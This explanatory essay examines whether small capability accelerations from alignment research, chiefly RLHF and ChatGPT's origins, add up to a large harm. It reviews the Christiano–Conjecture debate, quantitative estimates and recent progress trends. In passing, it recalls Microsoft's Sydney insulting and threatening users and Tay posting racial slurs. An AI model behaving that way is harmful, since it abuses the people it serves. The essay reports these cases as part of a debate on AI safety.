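# Do small accelerations of AI by alignment researchers add up to a large harm?

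## What is the argument, and where does it come from?

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people want, while capabilities research tries to increase what they can do. The two overlap. A language model that follows instructions is easier to control, but it is also easier to sell, and the revenue helps pay for larger models. A capability externality is a gain in capabilities, or in the speed of AI progress, that comes as a by-product of safety work.

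Many alignment researchers believe that very powerful AI could cause a catastrophe if it arrives before anyone knows how to align it, so they count it as a harm when their work also makes AI more capable, a side effect called a capability externality. One way to measure that harm is acceleration, meaning how much sooner dangerously powerful AI arrives because of the work. Most researchers would expect a single project to cause only a tiny acceleration, and they often cite this as a reason to go ahead, or point out that somebody else would have done the same work soon afterwards. Critics answer that these excuses fail once everybody uses them, because many tiny accelerations can add up to a large one.

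### Christiano and Conjecture, early 2023

The best-known version of this objection came out of a dispute over reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare or rate a model's outputs, and a second model learns from those judgements to predict which outputs people will prefer. Developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly.

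Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 and led the team for part of that time. On 25 January 2023, less than two months after the launch of ChatGPT, he published his reasons in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023), where he wrote that he still endorsed the work. He had wanted to work towards more ambitious methods, in which AI systems help people judge outputs that they cannot judge unaided. Those methods need the same machinery as RLHF for learning from expensive human judgements, and before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought such training was impractical. He believed someone had to build the simple version first and find out where it failed.

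Christiano then addressed the claim that RLHF makes AI systems more useful and profitable, and so hastens dangerous capabilities. He thought RLHF mattered little to revenue at the time, since training a model to imitate good human answers worked nearly as well. He expected it to matter more later, but by then it would be "increasingly overdetermined that people would have done it". An outcome is overdetermined when enough people contribute to it that no single one of them could have prevented it by abstaining. He also expected that, in general, the capabilities progress that comes incidentally from safety research is a small part of all progress, because safety researchers are few, do not aim at speed, and work in a field where adding people brings diminishing returns. He granted that the details of a particular case could overturn this. In a footnote added long afterwards, he guessed that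 his own work had brought powerful AI forward by a few days, and wrote that in some sense this was a big acceleration.

Conjecture, a company that does alignment research, replied three weeks after his post. Its *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) argues that anyone who sees more than a 10 per cent chance that unaligned AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) leads to catastrophe should regard speeding up public progress towards it as obviously bad. The company also disputed the idea that doing work others would soon do anyway hardly matters. It argued that few researchers work at the frontier, so an idea that looks obvious to one of them may go unused for years. It added that a step taken early on a rising curve can have large effects later.

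Conjecture then wrote the sentence that gave the argument its name. It called Christiano's stance "dangerous decision theory", because if every alignment researcher took a similar one, "their marginal accelerations would quickly add up". This point is about how many people contribute, so it would hold even if no single contribution grew over time, as the point about the rising curve suggests one might.

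### What replaceability excuses

Much of the disagreement is about counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened if they had not. This depends heavily on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would have done the same work otherwise. Suppose one team publishes a training method in January and a rival would have published it in July. The first team's counterfactual impact is then six months of earlier use, which is much less than the method's total impact. If the rival had been ready on the same day, the first team's impact would have been close to zero.

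A commenter on Christiano's post argued that the work on RLHF did no good if others would have developed it anyway, and did harm if they would not have. Christiano replied that doing things sooner and in a different way matters a great deal, and that in most of science and engineering this is the main kind of effect that anything has. That seems right, but it weakens both the commenter's objection and the excuse that someone else would have developed RLHF. If a six-month head start is worth having for alignment, then a six-month head start in commercial usefulness does real harm. The excuse limits that harm to the length of the head start but does not remove it.

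### The argument in steps

Conjecture gave the adding-up argument a single sentence and no figures. Written out, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Each piece of alignment research that accelerates AI does so by only a small amount.
2. The researcher excuses the acceleration because it is small, or because someone else would soon have done the work.
3. Every alignment researcher in a similar position can use the same excuse.
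4. When many of them use it, the accelerations accumulate into a large one.
5. So the shared way of deciding does large harm, although no single decision appears to.

The conclusion also follows only if acceleration is harmful. Conjecture assumed that it is, but Christiano thought that much of the harm cancels out, because some of the progress held back now would happen later, and more abruptly.

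Conjecture's reply on premise 4 only partly addressed Christiano's view. Conjecture answered as though he had excused only his own contribution, but he generally expected the by-products of all safety researchers' work to be small next to everyone else's progress. If he was right, the whole field could use the same excuse and still do little damage. The size of the field gives him some support. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay of the period, estimated that there were 300 full-time technical safety researchers, against perhaps 100,000 or more people in machine learning. This support is weak, because a handful of people at a leading company can matter more than thousands elsewhere, and the group that first applied RLHF to language models was small and worked at a leading company.

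The appeal to replaceability is easier to challenge, because it depends on who the replacement would be. If a purely commercial team would otherwise do the same work, then alignment researchers would have changed little even by all refusing, and the excuse holds even when all of them use it. But the replacement may be another alignment researcher, who does the work because they think a colleague otherwise would. In that case, the researchers could have prevented the work together, even though each was right that they could not prevent it alone.

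Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, argued in *What just happened?* (2026) that this had often happened. In his account, the main candidates for "someone else" were themselves researchers who professed to care about alignment and were offering the same justification. Christiano disagreed about RLHF. He thought that the OpenAI team behind ChatGPT would have used it, or something equally good, without him. One of his critics replied that the leader of that team had safety motives too. This disagreement is about facts, so no principle about sharing excuses will resolve it.

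The phrase "add up" can also mislead, because summing everyone's counterfactual impact does not give the impact of the group. A comment under Christiano's post gives the example of two founders, neither of whom would have started their company without the other. Each has a counterfactual impact equal to the whole company, so the sum is two companies. Replaceability produces the opposite error. If two laboratories would each have released the same method in the same week, each has an impact near zero, yet the method would not exist if both had refrained. Premise 4 requires comparing what happens if all the alignment researchers who would use the excuse go ahead with what happens if they all hold back.

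### Arithmetic, selection and choice

People who invoke the argument tend to run together three claims, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

The arithmetic claim is that the total acceleration from alignment research is large. This is an empirical claim, and testing it means estimating how much later dangerous AI would arrive if alignment researchers had all held back, allowing for what the rest of the industry would have done. The total could be large even if every researcher had weighed every project carefully, or small even if all of them had reasoned badly.

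Conjecture also argued in its post that work advancing capabilities for the sake of alignment will happen more often than is ideal, because one group can do it without any other group's agreement. If nine out of ten groups judge a risky project harmful and leave it alone, the tenth can still go ahead. That group is likely to have the most optimistic estimate of the project's effects, which may be mistaken. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. It doesn't require small accelerations to add up, since one project by one group is enough. Testing the argument means asking whether groups can act alone, how widely their estimates differ, and whether the optimists tend to be the ones in error.

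Conjecture also complained that investors' money, publications and prestige all reward capabilities work, which makes it easy to find arguments for that work. This bias is a separate source of error, because it pushes every group's estimate in the same direction and would remain even if the ten groups put the project to a vote.

The claim about choice is that a researcher should judge the general policy of accepting small accelerations, not just the single act. This is a claim in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. On one standard view, causal decision theory, one should choose the act with the best expected causal effects while holding other people's choices fixed. One researcher's restraint does not normally cause hundreds of others to hold back, so "what if everyone did that?" describes a bad outcome but does not by itself give any one person a reason to act differently.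 Ngo, for one, advises researchers to assume that they are choosing on behalf of a much wider range of people than themselves.

The claim about choice has to be tested philosophically, by asking whether the reasons for judging policies hold up and whether they give sensible answers in other cases. Measurement cannot settle it, because a researcher might accept that alignment research as a whole has done great harm and still ask why that counts against a project of their own that will bring AI forward by an hour. The arithmetic still matters, because if the total is small, judging the policy and judging the act will usually lead to the same verdict, and it will matter little which one a researcher does.

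### Deliberate and incidental acceleration

Conjecture's post was mainly about arguments for "intentionally advancing AI capabilities" to help alignment. Conjecture asked that the case for doing so be overwhelming before anyone acted on it. When readers pressed it about capability advances that are by-products of safety work, Conjecture said that these concerned it too, enough for it to keep a policy on hazardous information, but that deliberate acceleration concerned it most.

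Acceleration is deliberate when researchers raise capabilities to reach a safety goal. A team might build a stronger model to have something realistic to study, or draw out a model's hidden abilities early so that they don't surprise anyone later. Acceleration is incidental when a team pursues a safety result and capabilities improve as a side effect.

RLHF doesn't quite fit Conjecture's target. Christiano had described the capabilities progress as incidental, yet Conjecture quoted him as an example of the reasoning it wanted to stop. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, objected to this in a comment on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. He pointed out that "others would do it anyway" is an argument that advancing capabilities does little harm, and that nobody could reasonably use it to recommend pure capabilities work. Shah is right about the logic, but the excuse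 can still support a deliberate plan to advance capabilities. Someone could argue that a stronger model would help us study alignment, and that building it does little harm because our rivals will build one anyway.

The adding-up argument applies differently to the two kinds of acceleration. Deliberate acceleration tends to involve fewer people and have larger effects. Ngo's example is Dario Amodei, who pushed OpenAI to scale up its early language models and justified this in significant part by saying it would help alignment research. An effort of that size may be too large to fit premise 1. Critics could then object to it directly, without adding anything up, or ask whether the group that acted was the most optimistic one. In the discussion below his post, Christiano thought the big argument for a negative impact was that safety-minded people had helped train language models, rather than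 their work on RLHF.

Adding up matters most for incidental acceleration, where the contributions are many and each looks negligible. Incidental acceleration is also much harder to avoid. Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how people can supervise capable AI, replied to Ngo that progress in alignment will almost inevitably speed up commercialisation, because many of the most visible faults of AI products are alignment faults. A researcher can refuse every project that aims to raise capabilities and still have most of alignment research left to do, but if Marks is right, refusing every project that might raise them by accident would leave far less.

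## How much do many small accelerations add up to?

Christiano estimated the combined effect in a comment on Conjecture's post, after writing that a useful version of the post would have to be quantitative. He multiplied three numbers to compare the harm safety research does by speeding up AI with the good it does for safety.

### Christiano's estimate

- A is the number of researchers working on existential safety (preventing AI from causing extinction or a comparable disaster) divided by the number of all AI researchers. Christiano used 1 per cent or 10 per cent, depending on how broadly one counts, and thought these values more likely too high than too low.
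- B is how much safety researchers speed up capabilities if they ignore the side effects of their work, compared with how much they would by working on capabilities directly. He guessed 10 per cent.
- C is how much worse one month of acceleration is than one month of extra safety progress is good. He guessed 10.

Suppose the whole field makes one month of capabilities progress every month. Safety researchers would supply a share A of that progress if they worked on capabilities, but because they work on safety, they supply only A × B. With A at 1 per cent and B at 10 per cent, this is a thousandth of a month, or about 43 minutes. In the same month they advance safety research by a month. If a month of acceleration does C times as much harm as a month of safety progress does good, the harm divided by the benefit is A × B × C. With C at 10, this is 0.01 × 0.1 × 10 = 1 per cent. Raising A to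 its higher value of 10 per cent makes it 10 per cent.

C is as high as 10 because acceleration leaves less time for everything that prepares the world for powerful AI, and Christiano put safety research at about a tenth of that preparation. He thought C had been much lower in the past and would rise as more of the world began to respond to AI. By his reasoning, C should be higher now than in 2023, and the result rises in proportion to C.

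He thought people disagreed mainly about B. He said many people in the safety community put it at about 1, and at about 10 for just the work they consider good alignment research. The table gives the harm as a share of the benefit, with C at 10.

| | B = 0.1 | B = 1 | B = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1% | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| A = 10% | 10% | 100% | 1,000% |

Christiano wrote that side effects on capabilities would become worth thinking about at B = 1, and a major consideration in choosing projects at B = 10. This is an understatement for the larger value of A, because the harm cancels the whole benefit at B = 1. The combination in the bottom right corner, however, is impossible. If a tenth of all researchers each did ten times as much for capabilities as an ordinary capabilities researcher, they would produce as much progress as the entire field. B = 10 makes sense only for a small group with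 unusually useful ideas.

Some critics think safety researchers are such a group. One argued that they are unusually good at picturing AGI and at looking for designs more interesting than a larger version of the last model. Christiano replied that capabilities researchers also have plenty of clever ideas, and that the field persistently overvalues such ideas compared with spending more on larger models.

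He also listed corrections, most of which he thought made the problem smaller. Cheaper computing power, experience with products and a growing supply of trained people also bring powerful AI nearer, and he attributed less than 30 per cent of the progress to capabilities research. These corrections reduced his estimate of the harm to about 1 per cent of the benefit. Avoiding the harm would also hold back safety research, because researchers who gave up 30 per cent of safety topics would crowd into the remaining ones. He guessed that this would hold it back two to four times as much as doing 30 per cent less of everything.

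Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has argued that alignment progress has to happen in sequence, while many people can work on capabilities in parallel. That would make lost time more harmful than it is in the model, but Christiano disagreed and saw no evidence for Soares's claim. He thought many critics really believed that the safety work did not make anyone safer, in which case they should object to that directly.

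In a separate exchange, Christiano estimated that 10 per cent more capabilities researchers would speed up progress by only about 3 per cent, because researchers get in each other's way and progress depends so much on computing power. If a tenth of all researchers worked on safety and ignored side effects, he expected them to speed up progress by less than 1 per cent. This estimate and the 30 per cent correction both allow for computing power, so applying both in full would count it twice.

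### Adding up individuals

Another way to estimate the total is to start from individual people's contributions. In a footnote to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano guessed that he had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and that he had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He placed himself among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI in those years, but outside the top ten. He called these wild guesses, but the first two are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is a little over four days.

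Suppose that 20 people with safety motives each brought AI forward by 3 days. Simple addition gives a total of 60 days. If instead all safety research together sped up the field by 1 per cent for ten years, the total would be about five weeks. For comparison, Christiano guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks.

The first figure depends on how many people had such a large effect and whether their days of acceleration can be added together, since individual effects need not sum to the total. The second depends on the percentage and the number of years. All of these inputs are guesses, and doubling any of them doubles the corresponding figure.

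People with very small effects hardly change the first figure. If each of the 300 technical safety researchers counted in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* had brought AI forward by an hour, together they would have added 12.5 days, about a fifth of what the 20 added. So a large total is more likely to come from a few influential people than from hundreds of people with negligible effects, which doesn't quite fit the adding-up argument.

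Few people can have had as large an effect as Christiano guesses he had. If each of the top 100 accelerators added 0.3 per cent, together they added 30 per cent, which is all he attributed to capabilities research. That would leave nothing for the tens of thousands of other researchers. Either he overestimated his own effect, or he underestimated the effect of research as a whole, or the effects of the 100 overlap.

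The accelerations would add up to a year or more only under much stronger assumptions. To cut a year from a decade of progress, safety research would have to speed up the field by about 10 per cent. On Christiano's crowding estimate, a speedup of that size would take about a third more capabilities researchers. If safety researchers are 1 per cent of the field, each would have to speed it up as much as more than 30 capabilities researchers would.

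### Does an early push compound?

These sums assume that a day gained early is still one day at the end. Conjecture thought it could become much more than a day. Its post included a graph of two exponential curves, one of which gets a small early bump and reaches the first lethal AGI much sooner than the other.

Rohin Shah objected that the bump was not small. As drawn, it was worth a third to a half of all the time left before catastrophe. He then wrote down the model the graph seemed to imply:

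dC/dt = kC

Here C is the level of capabilities and k is a constant, so capabilities grow in proportion to their current level. The solution is C(t) = C₀ × exp(kt), where C₀ is the starting level.

Now suppose that on day s a discovery instantly adds the progress the field would have made over the next d days. Capabilities jump from C₀ × exp(ks) to C₀ × exp(k(s + d)), then grow at the same rate as before. On any later day t they stand at C₀ × exp(k(t + d)), the level the old curve would have reached d days later. If the old curve reached a dangerous level on day T, the new one reaches it on day T − d. That date does not depend on s, so a jump worth five days brings every later milestone forward by five days, whether the discovery comes early or late.

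The graph is misleading because the vertical gap between the curves keeps growing. Suppose capabilities double every 180 days and a discovery improves them by 2 per cent, which is about five days of progress. Five years later the gap is more than a thousand times its original size, but the dangerous level still arrives only about five days early.

Conjecture answered that it had drawn the graph to give an intuition, and offered another example. If a discovery brings in $2 billion of investment and this compounds at 20 per cent a year, it grows to over $12 billion in ten years. Shah asked why the discovery should be worth the same amount now as later. The example is weak here, because $2 billion is a much larger share of a small industry than of a large one. An early discovery of that size is worth more days, but d already includes them. We only need to ask how long the rest of the field would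 have taken to make the same progress at the time.

Shah's result holds for exponential growth and for any other growth in which the speed of progress depends only on the current level of capabilities, because the field then passes through the same levels at the same speeds, d days ahead of schedule. One commenter suggested that hyperbolic growth might behave differently. In the simplest version, dC/dt = kC², growth keeps accelerating until capabilities become infinite on a particular date. A 2 per cent improvement then removes about 2 per cent of the remaining time, which is 72 days if ten years remain but 7 days if one year remains. So under hyperbolic growth, an early improvement of a given percentage matters much more than a late one, but a jump worth d days of progress still brings that date forward by d days.

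An early push grows in days as well only if it changes something other than the level of capabilities. It might raise k by attracting investors and researchers. If k rises permanently by 1 per cent, the field saves 1 per cent of the remaining time, or about five weeks when ten years remain. Conjecture argued that chain-of-thought prompting, in which users get a model to write out its intermediate steps, had brought in attention and money by making models more impressive. It also argued that AI did not have to follow the path of large general-purpose language models, and that GPT-2 and GPT-3 had set the field on it. A push that decides which path a field takes could matter far more than its initial size suggests.

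Slower processes reduce the effect of an early acceleration. Building chip factories and training new researchers take time, however good AI looks today. Christiano thought it plausible that making AI look a year more advanced now would bring powerful AI forward by only half a year. A commenter from AI Impacts, which studies the history and future of AI progress, reported a small set of preliminary data on AI and other technologies, in which a large advance seemed to have no effect on the percentage rate of progress afterwards. This is weak evidence against both Conjecture's claim that early advances raise the rate and Christiano's expectation that progress slows down later.

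### What has changed since 2023

Christiano's inputs are now out of date. Even the older counts support his lower value for A. Hobbhahn and Räuker searched a preprint server for papers from 2021 and found 533 that matched a list of safety keywords, or 1.1 to 1.5 per cent of the 35,000 to 47,000 on machine learning and AI in general. The headcounts in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* give about 0.3 per cent. Hobbhahn and Räuker also thought safety researchers might be especially prone to cause acceleration because they focus on AGI, which is a reason to raise B even where A is low.

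The larger change concerns what drives progress. The less ideas matter compared with computing power, the less harm safety researchers can do by publishing them. Researchers usually measure the contribution of ideas as algorithmic progress. As Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains, better software lets developers reach the same capabilities with less computing power.

*What's going on with AI progress and trends?*, published in May 2025 by the safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated that algorithmic progress on useful tasks was equivalent to multiplying computing power by about 4.5 a year. It also estimated that the computing power used for training grew about 3.5 times a year, with spending growing 2.6-fold and each dollar buying 1.35 times as much computing power. On a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplication into addition, algorithms account for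 about 55 per cent of the combined growth.

More recent statements from Anthropic support this. Jared Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that better algorithms explained a large part of the recent gains, as the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

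Christiano assumed that capabilities research causes at most 30 per cent of progress. If it causes 55 per cent, his corrected estimate of the harm rises from about 1 per cent of the benefit to about 2 per cent. This adjustment is rough, because algorithmic progress partly depends on the computing power researchers need to run experiments, and because Christiano's list of causes also included products and trained people.

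Some ideas also gain more in importance than others. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a 2025 paper argued that a few algorithms produced the vast majority of the apparent efficiency gains in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model. If so, a few published ideas add a great deal and most add almost nothing, whether they come from safety researchers or anyone else.

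Those few may also look unimpressive at first, because their benefit grows with the size of the model. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and 4 times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. A researcher who tested such a technique only on small models would sincerely but wrongly report a tiny acceleration. This supports Conjecture's warning about early steps better than Conjecture's graph does.

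### Does automated research raise the effect of a published idea?

AI systems now do part of AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in June 2026 that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, measured mostly on software tasks.

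More code does not necessarily mean proportionally faster progress. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist compared OpenAI and Anthropic on an index of overall capabilities. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length and coding agents were still too weak to be the cause. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in late 2025. That increase may have come from reasoning training reaching Anthropic later, though people credited coding agents.

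If AI takes over most software research, each improvement could speed up later research. In models Davidson describes, the effect depends on r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. When r is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster, even with a fixed stock of chips. This resembles the hyperbolic case, in which an early improvement of a given percentage saves the most time. Estimates of r are weak. Davidson notes that growing computing power makes past efficiency gains look larger than they would have been without it, though he expects this bias to be small. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, in an article listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, warned that the whole debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise.

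Automation could make a published idea matter more by letting many more developers test and use it quickly. As the computing power required falls, even more developers can use it. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that most of Anthropic's frontier models used at most 10²⁶ operations in training. One proposal for international control treated public algorithms as safe because inspectors would monitor every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. That assumption fails if smaller, unmonitored clusters are enough.

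Anthropic acts as if knowledge of its methods would help competitors. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic also has commercial reasons for secrecy, so this is only modest evidence about the size of the effect.

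But automation also helps competitors find the same idea by themselves. Suppose a rival would have needed twelve months to discover a method, and automation doubles the speed of research everywhere. The rival now needs six months, so publishing the method saves it six months instead of twelve.

When progress speeds up, for whatever reason, a given improvement saves less time. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined figures that OpenAI had released on how well its models predict text from its own codebase. Since early 2026, the prediction error, on a logarithmic scale, had fallen about seven times faster than between 2022 and 2025. An improvement on this measure that once took OpenAI seven months now takes one, so giving OpenAI that improvement in advance would save it one month rather than seven.

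Publishing an idea therefore saves more calendar time than before only when automation speeds up the use of ideas more than their discovery. This is most likely for unusual ideas that AI agents can test quickly but would not have thought of. Critics who give B a high value believe that safety researchers produce such ideas.

B still matters more than any of the updated inputs. If safety researchers are 1 per cent of the field and algorithms account for 55 per cent of progress, ten years of safety research bring powerful AI forward by about 2 days at B = 0.1, 20 days at B = 1, and 200 days at B = 10. These figures ignore crowding, which would lower them. The right value of B depends on what safety researchers contributed and how soon others would have done the same, which headcounts and efficiency trends do not measure.

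## What do past cases of safety work speeding up AI show?

RLHF is the best-documented case of safety work that may have sped up AI. Its developers and their critics argued about it publicly, and the leader of the ChatGPT project has since described how his team built the chatbot.

### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015. According to his *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he joined OpenAI full time in 2017 and considered a test in which a program would stand in for the human judges. His manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that real human judgements would be more compelling. In the paper they published with colleagues that year, they trained software agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People had to judge less than 1 per cent of what the agents did.

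Applying RLHF to language models took longer. In mid-2017 Christiano built a prototype with Alec Radford, who later created the first GPT models, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI around then, and in 2018 he started a larger team to train language models on human feedback. He wanted to begin with RLHF and then go beyond it with debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides to help a person judge a hard question. The team finished its first project in 2019. It had to build much of the software for working with large language models, because colleagues were still developing GPT-2.

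Irving then left for DeepMind and Christiano took over. In its next paper, the team improved the method until it seemed ready for use in products, and some members began to apply it there. They became a separate team under Ryan Lowe and produced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions instead of just continuing a text. Christiano left at the start of 2021.

ChatGPT came from another team, led by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. In May 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the project grew out of WebGPT, a system that answered questions by browsing the web. Users usually want to ask follow-up questions, so the next version had to hold a conversation. His team built it on GPT-3.5, which finished training in early 2022. The project then lost OpenAI's attention for a while, because GPT-4 finished training in August and colleagues were getting impressive results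 by teaching it to follow instructions. Schulman's team later combined the instruction data with its own chat data, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

### How much did ChatGPT speed up AI?

In a reply to Christiano's post, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote that ChatGPT had about the same effect as $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He attributed most of that effect to RLHF, which he saw as the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

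Christiano at first called the figure totally unreasonable. He argued that if ChatGPT deserved so much credit, then so did the existence of OpenAI, the release of GPT-3, the decisions of Google's leaders and much else, and the total would far exceed the actual variation in investment. Someone in the thread pointed out that effects do not add up this way. If a hundred independent causes each push investment up or down by $10 billion, many cancel out, so the typical total change is $10 billion times the square root of 100, which is $100 billion, not $1 trillion.

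Much of the disagreement was resolved once Habryka explained that he was counting all investment in AI, which he estimated at $200 billion to $500 billion a year. Christiano accepted that ChatGPT had raised this by 2 to 5 per cent. He guessed that such an increase would bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Overall, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks.

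Habryka's own estimate was 8 to 16 weeks. He expected the extra money to speed up AGI three to five times as much as other AI spending, because more of it would go to companies trying to build AGI. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives three to ten weeks. Habryka went higher because he also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between Google and Microsoft. When analysts estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users within two months, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

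The release of GPT-4 offers a rough check on these figures. Christiano thought that ChatGPT caused such a stir because the public had fallen far behind on what language models could do, and that people would have caught up by the time GPT-4 came out. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have caused the same excitement on the same date without ChatGPT, then ChatGPT brought the boom forward by about 15 weeks, and powerful AI probably by less, since a boom can't speed up the building of chip factories much. The top of Habryka's range would then look too high. But without ChatGPT's success, OpenAI might have released GPT-4 later, or without a free chat interface.

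OpenAI did not expect the boom. Schulman told Kara Manke of UC Berkeley that nobody at OpenAI was very excited about ChatGPT, because they already had a much stronger model in GPT-4. The 30 or 40 friends and relatives who had tested it liked it, but none raved about it. If the people who built ChatGPT could not foresee its effect a few weeks in advance, alignment researchers were unlikely to foresee it in 2017.

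### How much of that was due to RLHF?

RLHF contributed to the boom only to the extent that a chatbot trained another way would have been less successful. Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily use. He expected OpenAI could have had a very similar effect by training a model to imitate good dialogues. Habryka put RLHF's share at half or more, which on his original figures means at least four to eight weeks of acceleration.

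Both sides looked for evidence in two models that OpenAI sold to developers. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the model outputs that human reviewers rated highest, and text-davinci-003 with RLHF in the usual sense. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. A commenter who had used the models on most days for a year agreed, and said the big improvement had come earlier, from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002. Another commenter found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in conversation, and ChatGPT clearly better on the day it came out.

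OpenAI used human ratings to train both models, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of human feedback. At most, it shows that one way of using the ratings was modestly better than another. The earlier, larger improvement does not isolate the effect either, because text-davinci-002 also started from a better base model than GPT-3.

Habryka found further evidence in February 2023, when Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing. The chatbot, known as Sydney, soon insulted and threatened some users. Habryka called it "economically unviable". Relying on a guess by the writer Gwern Branwen that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, he concluded that RLHF made the difference between a chatbot a company could sell and one it could not. Christiano thought Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly. It often repeated itself, and he had not seen that even in text-davinci-002 or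 an early version of Google's chatbot LaMDA, neither of which had gone through RLHF.

Schulman's later account weakens Habryka's evidence. Sydney ran on GPT-4. Schulman told Patel that when OpenAI first tried to make GPT-4 follow instructions, using its main reinforcement-learning methods, the model also sometimes produced "pretty unhinged outputs". So Sydney's behaviour doesn't reliably show that Microsoft had skipped RLHF.

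The two men also disagreed about whether Schulman's team would have built ChatGPT without the earlier safety work. Christiano pointed out that Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models because of GPT-3's success. Habryka answered that Schulman cared about safety, and might have left RLHF alone if someone had argued forcefully that it would remove an obstacle to selling AI. He added that the only other capabilities-focused laboratory to set up its own RLHF system was Anthropic, where many of the staff came from OpenAI. He put the time between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was about two and a half years, which helps his case.

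Schulman's interviews give each of them some support. He told Patel that he changed his team's direction after GPT-3, as Christiano said. But he told Manke that he joined in after colleagues had trained language models to write summaries, because he saw the potential in "that whole research direction". The summarisation work came from Christiano's team. WebGPT, which led to ChatGPT, already relied on the same kind of training. Its full title, as the podcast TalkRL lists it, ends in "with human feedback".

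Schulman told Patel that someone with access to GPT-3.5 could have made something "decently close" to ChatGPT without reinforcement learning. He said this would have taken several rounds in which people edited the model's own outputs, not just one round of imitating human-written text, and he described that process as looking more like reinforcement learning. He also thought that adding a chat interface to OpenAI's latest instruction-following model would have come decently close, but OpenAI had trained that model with reinforcement learning too.

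Christiano therefore seems to have been right that the interface mattered a lot and that OpenAI could have done without the reinforcement-learning step. Habryka seems to have been right that plain imitation was a poor substitute. Both alternatives Schulman described depend on people repeatedly judging or correcting a model's outputs, and Irving's and Christiano's teams had done much to make that practical at OpenAI.

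Such training later became more valuable, as Christiano had expected. Between its release and May 2024, GPT-4 gained about 100 points on a scale based on which of two answers people prefer, which means that people prefer the newer version about 64 per cent of the time. Schulman attributed most of the gain to post-training, the stage that includes RLHF, though he also mentioned better and more plentiful data.

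Christiano conceded that starting early had brought less benefit than he had hoped. He had expected the more ambitious methods that build on RLHF to start working with one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but was wrong by a factor of about 100. He thought the most compelling argument against his work was that he could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime. The smaller benefit matters even if the acceleration was small, because the benefit of starting early was supposed to justify the acceleration.

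### Does alignment work sell AI?

Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer at the Astera Institute, thinks RLHF is typical of practical alignment work. He has argued since *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023) that such work speeds up AI. He usually contrasts ChatGPT with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016 and that quickly learned from users to post racial slurs and deny the Holocaust. He thinks AI would still be a minor news story if ChatGPT had behaved like that.

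Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, calls alignment work "market-supplied safety", meaning safety that companies provide because it is profitable. He argues that this work makes AI systems more attractive as products by keeping them acceptable to customers, governments and the media, and that this draws money into building stronger systems. In *Which Future?* (2026), he says that nearly all the technical alignment work at the leading companies also serves their business goals. He describes a feedback loop in which alignment researchers help AI spread faster, which leads more people to train as alignment researchers. He calls Christiano's defence of RLHF thoughtful but unconvincing.

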